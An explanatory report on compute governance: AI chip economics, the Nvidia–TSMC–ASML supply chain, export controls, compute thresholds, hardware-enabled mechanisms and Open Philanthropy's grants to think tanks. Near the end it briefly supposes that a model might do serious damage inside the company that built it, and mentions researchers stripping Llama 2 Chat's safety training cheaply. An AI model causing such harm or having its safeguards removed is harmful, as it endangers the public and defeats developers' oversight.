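# Philanthropic Funding of Research on AI Chip Controls and AI Security Policy

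## What is compute governance, and who paid for research on it?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power, or "compute". A government practises it when it requires licenses to export advanced chips, or when it makes developers report training runs above a certain size. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funded much of the think-tank research on such measures. From 2019 it made grants to groups that studied chip export controls, legal thresholds based on the amount of computation used, chips that could help enforce rules, and ways to protect finished AI models from theft. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

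*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by nineteen authors, sorts the uses of compute by what they let a government do: see who is building what, change who gets to build it, or stop someone who breaks the rules. Compute is appealing as a policy tool because officials can count chips and withhold them, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public.

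### AI chips and training compute

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A laptop's general-purpose processor, the CPU, does most of its calculations in sequence. An AI chip does a very large number of identical, independent calculations at once. This suits neural networks because nearly all their work is multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. An AI chip also uses lower-precision numbers, so it needs fewer transistors for each calculation.

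AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs, according to *AI Chips*, an April 2020 primer by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace. They also estimated that a developer using older AI chips would pay at least ten times as much overall as one using newer chips, largely because older chips use so much more electricity.

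A developer trains a model by running data through a network and gradually adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights. Each pass requires arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP over the whole run is the model's training compute, which grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses the data.

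A worked example gives the scale. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law and policy. Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, which is about right for the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and that the developer gets 40 percent of the peak in practice. The run then needs

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

One chip would take almost 8,000 years to do what a cluster of 25,000 chips could do in about 116 days. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 chips of an older type, the A100, to train GPT-4, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

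The world's stock of AI compute is far larger than any one cluster. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates it at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most AI compute goes to inference, which is running finished models for users. A training run takes vastly more compute than a single query, but there are a great many queries.

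### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

Different companies usually handle a chip's design, fabrication and packaging. The designer produces a blueprint of the circuit. The factory, or foundry, prints that blueprint onto a silicon wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, repeating this layer by layer over hundreds of steps. Another plant cuts up the wafer, tests the pieces and packages the good ones, often together with memory chips.

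Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. IAPS puts its share of the AI chip market at an estimated 80 to 95 percent, but excludes Google's chips because Google rents them out from its own data centers instead of selling them. This is a big omission, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's in-house chips gave it more AI compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon had. Nvidia's near-monopoly is therefore over the chips that companies can buy, which are also the ones that customs officers might find in a shipment.

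The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, dominates fabrication. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for second-placed Samsung, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures cover phone chips and many other products. TSMC's share has been even higher for the finer manufacturing processes used to make advanced chips, for which Sastry and colleagues cite a figure of about 90 percent in 2020.

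TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography systems, the machines that project the patterns. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that ASML's catalogue, *Our products*, lists as "unique to ASML". Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML uses 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

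A developer who wants the best chips on the open market therefore depends on a Californian designer, a Taiwanese foundry and a Dutch toolmaker, so the United States and its partners can cut off supply at several points. Estimates of how long this will last differ. Low and colleagues use ASML's own slow progress as their reference case and anchor their forecast for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip*, a more worried commentary from the Czech outlet Lidovky.cz, cites a Reuters report that China had a working EUV prototype by the end of 2025, built partly from components of older ASML machines, and aims to make functioning chips with it in 2028. It also cites the analyst Dylan Patel's prediction of "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV by 2030. These views are closer than they look, because moving from a prototype to mass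 production can take years. ASML shipped its first EUV production system in 2013, and chipmakers began high-volume production with the technology only in 2019.

### Four policy levers

Export controls require a government license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On October 7, 2022, BIS barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organizations, which limited what Chinese developers could buy right away. It also put strict controls on the machines and software China would need to make such chips itself, which limits what Chinese factories can produce later. BIS updated the rules in October 2023, and the United States began loosening its chip controls in 2025.

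A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above these thresholds had to notify the government of their plans and share their safety test results. When Sastry and colleagues wrote four months later, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The method's main weakness, which they also described, is that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and regulators have to keep changing the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

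A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of its low-level software, that verifies or limits how or where someone uses it. Location verification, for example, confirms roughly where a chip is, so an exporter could notice if a shipment to one country had ended up in another. Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger controls, including physical limits on the connections between chips, which would stop a buyer from linking them into a cluster big enough for frontier training, and multiparty control, which would block a risky training run until several parties agreed to it. They warn that compute policies vary widely in readiness and that some still need basic research.

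Protecting model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, differs from the other measures because it does not restrict anyone's chips. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips for months, but running a copy takes comparatively few, so someone who steals the weights gets the model without buying the hardware needed to train it. An export control that stops every restricted chip at the border still fails if the weights leak. Researchers at RAND devised a scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5, that grades a developer by the strength of the attacker it could withstand.

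### The funder

Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety work in 2015. Because the field was so unsettled in those early years, Open Philanthropy concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training specialists, according to *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger, the organization's chief executive, and Oehlsen.

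Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name by saying that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014, to causes from malaria to farm animals, and that it changed its name because it was doing more work for other donors. Those donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025 up to mid-November. Little of this outside money probably paid for research on chips. Most of it went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and the AI grants made before 2024 predate nearly all of it.

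Most of the staff who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that generally does not pay out the grants itself. It sends recommendations to a separate public charity, to Good Ventures, or to outside bodies such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sit on the boards of both the LLC and the organization's research arm, and Tuna chairs both boards, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

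A grant usually starts with a program officer, the title that Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, used for the staff mainly responsible for recommending grants. (Holden Karnofsky was a founder of the organization.) Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual course from there:

1. The officer talks to a possible grantee and sends a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague.
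2. If the colleague agrees, the officer investigates, typically for one to three months, and takes up about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
3. The officer makes the case in a longer write-up, and senior leadership decides, often within a week or two.
4. The organization formally recommends the grant to whichever entity will pay, and that entity does its own legal checks.

The third step, leadership's conditional approval, effectively decides whether a grant is made. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants are paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a change. Certain senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool outside the standard approval process, and renewals can go faster. Program officers check in by telephone or with a form, commonly every six months, and by default the organization does not ask for formal written reports.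 Outsiders will therefore often find no report on what a grant produced. This is current practice, and the grants of 2019 may have been handled somewhat differently.

### The groups it funded

Six recipients matter most for research on compute and AI security:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's advanced research agency.
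- RAND is a large nonprofit research organization that has advised the US military and other parts of government since the 1940s.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defense and foreign policy.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a younger and smaller think tank that works only on AI.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and was the home of Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors of the 2024 survey, when it came out.
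- The Institute for Security and Technology, in the San Francisco Bay Area, studies the security risks of new technologies.

The grantees received some of their money as general support, which they could spend on any of their work, and some as grants earmarked for specific projects. A grant earmarked for a study of chip smuggling links the donor to that study, while general support shows only that the donor helped fund the organization where the authors worked. Grantees also produced basic explanatory literature, including CSET's and IAPS's primers on chips.

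### Evidence that research reached policy

Four kinds of evidence can suggest that research affected a government decision. The strongest is citation, where officials name the research as a reason for their decision. The second is participation in drafting, where a researcher helped write the rule or advised the people who wrote it. The third is the movement of staff into government, which shows that someone with certain ideas had the opportunity to act on them, but not that they did. The weakest is a match of content and timing, where a group proposes a measure and a government later adopts something like it. Even a citation can mislead, because officials sometimes add one after they have already decided.

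Policies that resemble earlier research proposals are easy to find, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the research influenced them. Executive Order 14110, for example, contained a know-your-customer provision that required cloud computing providers to report when a foreign customer rented enough compute for a very large training run. Sastry and colleagues observe in their survey that researchers had already proposed such a rule to close a possible loophole in the October 2022 export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying chips but not from renting time on them. But Heim and Janet Egan, who co-wrote the survey, had proposed the rule themselves, so they were partly judging their own success. The gap was also visible to anyone who read the 2022 rule closely, including the officials who wrote it.

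What one needs to know is how much likelier the match would be if the research had an effect than if it had none, that is, the ratio

P(match | effect) / P(match | no effect).

If the paper and the rule share an obvious fix to an obvious gap, both probabilities are high and their ratio is close to one, so the match is almost no evidence that the paper influenced the rule. A shared odd detail, such as an unusual technical parameter, is much stronger evidence, because two groups would seldom arrive at it separately.

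The government's interests can also influence what researchers study. Khan and Mann opened their 2020 primer by saying that the US government was already considering how to control the spread of AI technology. If later controls resembled CSET's recommendations, one possible reason is that CSET chose its subject with the government's interest in mind. Another is the number of ideas the field publishes. The 2024 survey alone discusses twelve illustrative mechanisms, and with that many proposals, some will match later laws even if no one in government read them.

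Crediting the donor also requires showing that the grant led to the research. Even if a rule cites a paper by name, a think tank with general support and several other funders might have written that paper without the donor's grant.

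## How much did the funder give, and how much of it was for compute?

Starting in 2019, Open Philanthropy made the awards listed below, which total about $179 million, to seven groups that study compute governance or AI security. It earmarked $445,930 of that, about a quarter of 1 percent, for projects on chips or compute. The rest was general support, broad grants for AI policy work, or gifts that RAND's president could spend at his discretion. Some of that money also paid for research on compute, but nobody outside the groups can say exactly how much.

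### The awards

The amounts below come from grant pages on the websites of the funder and of Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. These pages include Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Each amount covers the whole term of the award. Rethink Priorities, one of the recipients, is a research group.

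| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose and term | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of the center, five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, three years | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | President's discretion | Good Ventures |
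| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | President's discretion | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | President's discretion | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | President's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | President's discretion | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | President's discretion | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2020 | $450,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
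| GovAI | by 2023 | $2,556,800 | Field-building and a research assistant | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | September 2022 | $50,532 | Compute workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support, two grants | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, two grants | Good Ventures |
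| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $2,916,898 | Salaries and operating costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support, two years | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, three years | Good Ventures |
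| CNAS | after July 2022 | $8,324,325 | Renewal, three years | Good Ventures |
| Rethink Priorities | after March 2022 | $154,801 | Hardware security features | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | March 2025 | $240,597 | Chip export control enforcement | Good Ventures |

CSET accounts for $101.92 million, or 57 percent of the total. The table leaves out three CNAS grants, totaling $242,281, for a working group on military AI, Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security, and planning. It also leaves out a May 2025 grant to GovAI, which Good Ventures mentions without an amount, and a $10 million gift to RAND in September 2025. The RAND gift, spread over three years, was for evaluating AI systems and testing them for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

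Some of the figures have been revised or differ between sources. Open Philanthropy's site originally listed the July 2022 CNAS grant as $4,816,710, and the funder changed it to the higher figure in April 2024. An article on CSET's website puts the center's third round at $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder does, and describes it as enough to last through 2025. *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page on the aggregator Grantable, lists $17.89 million to Georgetown for CSET in 2023. This is probably an installment of the 2021 award, so adding it to the table would count the same money twice.

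### The three earmarked grants

The GovAI workshop brought together specialists in chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance to discuss compute policies that could reduce existential risk from AI. The Rethink Priorities grant was for AI governance research "with a focus on hardware security features", so even some of this money may have gone to other topics.

The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology is the most specific. Philip Reiner and Steve Kelly were to investigate why compliance with export controls fails and to design a better enforcement program involving several agencies. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* states that the purpose was to "develop and build support for proposals", so the grant paid for promoting the proposals as well as developing them.

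Searching grant titles for the word "compute" is a poor way to find grants for work on governing compute. It would miss the export control grant and turn up Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, a $2,587,634 award that lets Jacob Steinhardt's lab buy computing power for its own experiments. That award is almost six times as large as the three earmarked grants combined.

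Chips are also rare in the titles of the funder's other awards. Open Philanthropy lists 25 AI grants from 2025, totaling roughly $28 million. Only the export control grant names chips in its title, and it accounts for less than 1 percent of that total. The list also includes $615,000 for the University of Illinois to work on zero-knowledge proofs for secure AI audits. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, and researchers hope to use such proofs to verify what chips are doing without exposing the user's secrets. This grant could therefore reasonably count as compute governance, which would more than double the earmarked total.

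### Discretionary gifts at RAND

RAND received $32 million in six gifts for AI-related work between April 2023 and May 2025. Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend each gift. Good Ventures cites his record as CSET's founding director and later in the White House as a reason for the first one.

Matheny spread the largest gift, $10.5 million in October 2023, over several initiatives. Open Philanthropy names four: a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. He chose the same four for the May 2025 gift. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much each one received. The research fund is the most obvious source of money for a paper on chips, though a trainee or a China specialist might also write one. Matheny put all $6 million of the August 2024 gift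 into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which makes that money a little easier to follow but still doesn't connect it to particular studies.

Matheny probably did not have full discretion over how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million that was formally his to spend, and he designated it for biosecurity. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the funder's biosecurity work, had recommended that gift. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, recommended most of the AI gifts. Open Philanthropy and RAND probably agreed on the subject in advance and left Matheny to choose the projects.

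This arrangement gives RAND's researchers some distance from the donor, who does not have to approve each study. It also gives the president a great deal of power, because researchers who want the money have to persuade him. Outsiders can connect a gift to a report only if RAND discloses the link.

### Does general support make a grantee more independent?

A donor can choose the research question by earmarking a grant, whereas general support leaves that choice to the grantee and prevents the donor from cancelling a paper it dislikes by withdrawing the paper's budget. According to its *Funding Policy*, CSET decides what to study based on policymakers' questions and its own staff's judgment. This is CSET's description of itself, but it fits the way Open Philanthropy funded it.

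Any pressure on CSET would come at renewal. When CSET announced the enlarged agreement that took its funding above $100 million, it called this a vote of confidence from its "main funder" in its work and its "policy outcomes". A donor that renews on the basis of outcomes doesn't need to choose topics, because the grantee can work out what the donor values. The donor also chooses whom to fund. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left CSET, but it made the $38.92 million award when Dewey Murdick was director, so its support depended less on one person than it had expected.

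How much this matters depends on what other funding a group has. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $300,000 in December 2023 and $275,000 in October 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation gave it $250,000 to study the federal government's use of generative AI. Together, these grants come to less than 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy committed.

CNAS's 2022 grant averaged $1.7 million a year, or about 12 percent of its 2024 revenue of $14.06 million, as reported in InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. CNAS could probably survive losing the grant, but its AI program's staff might lose their jobs. It also has smaller AI donors, such as Founders Pledge, which gave $156,770 for a project on how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI, according to *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*.

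General support tends to protect a group's freedom to choose its topics, but it also makes the money hard to trace. Earmarking all of it would make the spending easy to audit but give the donor far more say over the research.

### An estimate of compute's share

The total spent on compute governance, C, is the earmarked money plus some share of everything else:

C = E + s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + s₅G₅

Here E is $445,930, each G is the amount in the table of awards that one of the five larger groups received without a compute earmark, and each s is the share of that amount the group spent on compute. C is $445,930 if every share is zero and $179 million if every share is one. Neither extreme is plausible, since all five groups have published on compute and also work on other things.

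Descriptions of the groups' work narrow the range a little. Good Ventures lists compute governance as one of IAPS's three fields. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes a program that covers military AI, Chinese decision-making and economic security tools, a category that includes export controls. The Hewlett Foundation says CSET's subjects include the future of work, the military, cybersecurity and biotechnology. GovAI spends part of its money on training people who want to enter the field.

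| Group | Money without a compute earmark | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $101.9 million | 5% ($5.1 million) | 20% ($20.4 million) |
| RAND | $32.0 million | 5% ($1.6 million) | 25% ($8.0 million) |
| GovAI | $15.7 million | 5% ($0.8 million) | 25% ($3.9 million) |
| IAPS | $15.3 million | 25% ($3.8 million) | 50% ($7.6 million) |
| CNAS | $13.5 million | 10% ($1.3 million) | 30% ($4.0 million) |

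Including the earmarked grants, the total for compute is about $13 million using the low guesses and about $44 million using the high ones, or 7 to 25 percent of the money. The guess for CSET's share matters most, because each percentage point changes the total by $1.02 million, more than twice the three earmarked grants combined. Counting CSET's staff time by topic would improve the estimate more than finding another dozen small grants.

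The estimate also omits groups outside the table. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $5.42 million to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $4.13 million in general support to Epoch AI, which supplies data on chips and training runs that many compute proposals rely on. Some of this money presumably paid for work on compute.

Even perfect accounts would not show what the funder caused, because money is fungible. If the Institute for Security and Technology would have used its own reserves to study export enforcement anyway, the real effect of the $240,597 "chip" grant would have been to free that amount for another project. Conversely, if a think tank's other donors refuse to pay for work on chips, general support may be the only reason that a chip paper exists.

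### Other funders of chip research

Other donors have given more for the engineering of hardware-enabled mechanisms, one part of the field, than Open Philanthropy gave through its three earmarked grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a single round of $4.1 million, about nine times as much, for hardware that would let several parties verify that everyone was keeping to an agreement on AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied $2.7 million, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute $1 million, and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

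The largest recommended awards in that round were $1,342,000 for two projects at the company Earendil and $1,229,000 for Amodo Design. TamperSec, another company, was recommended for $461,000, and several universities for about $1 million in total. The fund lists the purpose of most of these awards as "General support", although the whole round was devoted to one kind of hardware. A search for earmarked grants would miss awards listed this way, so comparisons of funders based on such labels can be very misleading.

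Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* that it expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. Until June 2025, it accepted proposals for prototypes of location verification, for tamper-resistant enclosures for existing Nvidia chips, and for teams to attack both. The range shows planned awards rather than actual payments, but even its lower end is more than four times Open Philanthropy's earmarked total.

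These sums do not make the other donors larger funders of compute governance overall than Open Philanthropy. The other donors paid mostly for engineering, while Open Philanthropy paid mostly for policy institutes. If even 5 percent of CSET's money went to compute, that amount would exceed the whole Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Some grants from other donors will also reflect Coefficient Giving's choices, because it now develops portfolios of AI grant recommendations for outside funders.

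## Why did the funder come to favor compute?

Open Philanthropy began paying for AI policy work before it had decided which policies to support. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he had no concrete list of goals to promote. He described the CSET grant as a way to give governments better advice on topics such as technology competition between great powers, so the largest awards to a group that studies chips were not originally motivated by a focus on compute. By April 2023 he had published a list of twelve policy ideas, half of which concerned compute or security.

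### Sign uncertainty

In 2020, Muehlhauser aimed to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For many policy goals, he did not know whether success would help or hurt, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by raising economic growth, but it might also leave too little time to develop safeguards.

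He gave an example of what it does to a grant's value. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of success stays the same, but a third of the chance of doing nothing becomes a chance of losing 100 units. The grant now has a 40 percent chance of doing nothing, a 20 percent chance of harm and the same 40 percent chance of benefit:

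0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

Each unit now costs $50,000. More generally, if p is the chance of the benefit and q the chance of an equally large harm, the value is 100(p − q). A funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, as long as a few succeed spectacularly, but far fewer that backfire. Open Philanthropy also wanted a high return on each dollar, so a grant with a positive expected value could still not be worth making.

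The post's model of success came from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and in its 1991 report Ash Carter and others warned that Soviet nuclear weapons might fall into the wrong hands. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then helped draft their bill, which by 2013 had paid to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser cautioned readers not to infer that AI risks resembled loose warheads. Another difference matters for his argument. Few people in Washington can have doubted that securing the warheads was good, whereas in AI policy the funder first had to work out what to ask for.

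### The 2023 list

Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote that the opinions were his own and not those of Open Philanthropy or of the AI developer Anthropic, on whose board he sat. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, reproduced the ideas with a similar disclaimer. Although the list was therefore not the funder's policy, grantees had good reason to pay attention to it, because Muehlhauser led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance. He also ended the list with a form, which he and some colleagues would read, for people who wanted to develop or advocate the ideas.

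Three of the ideas applied to hardware. Muehlhauser wanted the government to require cutting-edge chips to have security features that could verify compliance with export controls, limit how many chips a user could link together, or shut chips down in an emergency. Firmware updates could add some of these features to chips already in use, though features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with. He also wanted the government to track advanced chips and license anyone who assembled them into large clusters. Without tracking, developers could evade licensing by building clusters from undeclared chips. Finally, he wanted a way to shut down clusters quickly, such as a power cutoff that hackers couldn't reach over a network. As far as he knew, most data centers had no quick shutdown mechanism.

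The other three concerned security. Developers of frontier models would have to meet strict standards for cyber, physical and personnel security, even while a model was in training, and the government would fund research on defending against theft. The government would also control exports of the models themselves. Muehlhauser suggested applying these controls to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example as much as $1 billion could buy at the time. He also proposed restricting some remote access, because a competitor can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that performs about as well.

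Muehlhauser explained little of his reasoning, but he wrote in a footnote on what he had left out that he had not given priority to laws that would merely slow AI down, such as a stricter copyright rule for training data. He thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later. This probably explains much of why compute would appeal to someone with the doubts he had in 2020. A person who does not know whether slowing AI would be good can still want the government to know where the chips are and to be able to act. It remains uncertain whether creating this ability would do more good than harm, because a government might use it badly, but the hardest judgment can wait until there is more evidence.

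According to the same footnote, by April 2023 he weakly expected "US boosting" measures, such as subsidies for chip factories, to do net harm because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He had weakly favored these measures a year earlier.

### Export controls and a single supply chain

The twelve ideas also did not include hardware export controls, which the United States already had. Muehlhauser saw "both pros and cons" in these controls but thought some of his other ideas might need them. He singled out the controls on chipmaking tools because they help preserve a unified supply chain that later measures could apply to.

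Suppose, for example, that the United States one day requires every advanced chip to verify its location. The rule could reach every buyer in the world if all such chips come from factories that depend on American, Dutch and Japanese tools, but it would not cover advanced chips that China makes on its own. Withholding the tools from China delays its production of those chips.

Withholding chips may hasten the development of a separate Chinese supply chain. Chinese firms that cannot buy from Nvidia become guaranteed customers for a Chinese rival, and Sastry and colleagues warned that restricting chips gives China a stronger incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. The October 2022 controls on chips and on chipmaking tools may therefore work against each other. Someone who cared only about keeping the supply chain unified might sell China chips with security features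 but refuse to sell it the tools. Muehlhauser did not propose this, and there are other reasons to withhold chips, but his argument supports the tool controls much better than the chip controls.

The funder's interest in compute predated the list. It made its grant for GovAI's compute workshop in September 2022, a month before those controls.

### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues published the fullest case for compute in February 2024, too late to have caused the funder's interest. The group also had close ties to the funder. Several of them worked at its grantee GovAI, and Julian Hazell, one of the primary authors, was a program associate at Open Philanthropy by October 2023. The paper lists only GovAI and the Oxford Internet Institute as his affiliations.

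The authors compared compute with the other things a developer needs and with the resulting trained model. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
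| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large clusters need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But a satellite picture of a data center doesn't show what its computers are doing, and most large data centers also run ordinary software. A determined government could also build a data center underground.

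Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and because two people cannot use the same computing capacity at once. Published algorithms cannot be controlled this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Researchers have no comparable specifications, and citation counts are a poor guide to their talent. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about.

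Concentrated supply strengthens the other three properties, since a regulator has only a few companies to deal with. Supply is more concentrated for compute than for nuclear technology. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59. But customs officers cannot find chips with a radiation detector, as they can uranium.

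The case for controlling compute depends largely on the limits of regulating how people use AI, as governments do with most products. Sastry and colleagues think such rules are necessary but insufficient for the gravest risks. A copy of a model runs on few enough chips to escape notice, people who steal a model will not obey rules on its use, and a model might do serious damage inside the company that built it, before any release.

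### Cheaper training

Compute is most useful for governing AI when dangerous capabilities require a lot of it, when it is expensive, and when it has to sit in one large data center. Sastry and colleagues concede that all three conditions are weakening. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, a dollar buys more operations every year, and better communication between machines may let developers split a training run across several sites.

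They reply that reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper while reaching the frontier gets more expensive. According to the figures they cite, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year, while the number of operations a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. If both rates hold, the cost of a frontier run roughly triples each year, and few companies can afford to keep pace.

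Meanwhile, matching an existing AI capability gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, and the rental price and chip speed in their footnote imply about $520 million. At the historical rate of improvement, hardware alone would take 13 to 17 years to cut that cost a hundredfold. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which would make it affordable sooner and make a fixed legal threshold out of date. Compute controls can therefore affect when a capability spreads and to whom, but they probably can't prevent it from spreading. Sastry and colleagues agree, and want society to use the time gained to build defenses, partly with the compute that governments can still control.

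How well controls on compute work depends on which models are dangerous. If the newest and largest models pose most of the risk, the controls will work for as long as greater scale keeps producing better models. They will work less well if a model of modest size can do terrible damage. Rules about large clusters would not have applied to the training of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Nor would they have stopped the researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

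As the world's chip stock grows, it also becomes easier for a regulator to miss enough chips for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that the stock in May 2026 was around 20 million H100 equivalents. A regulator who accounted for 99.8 percent of it would still have lost track of 40,000 chips, and 25,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Hiding a frontier run would be harder. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every six months after that, those of May 2026 would need about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Finishing one in four months would take some 400,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the world's supply.

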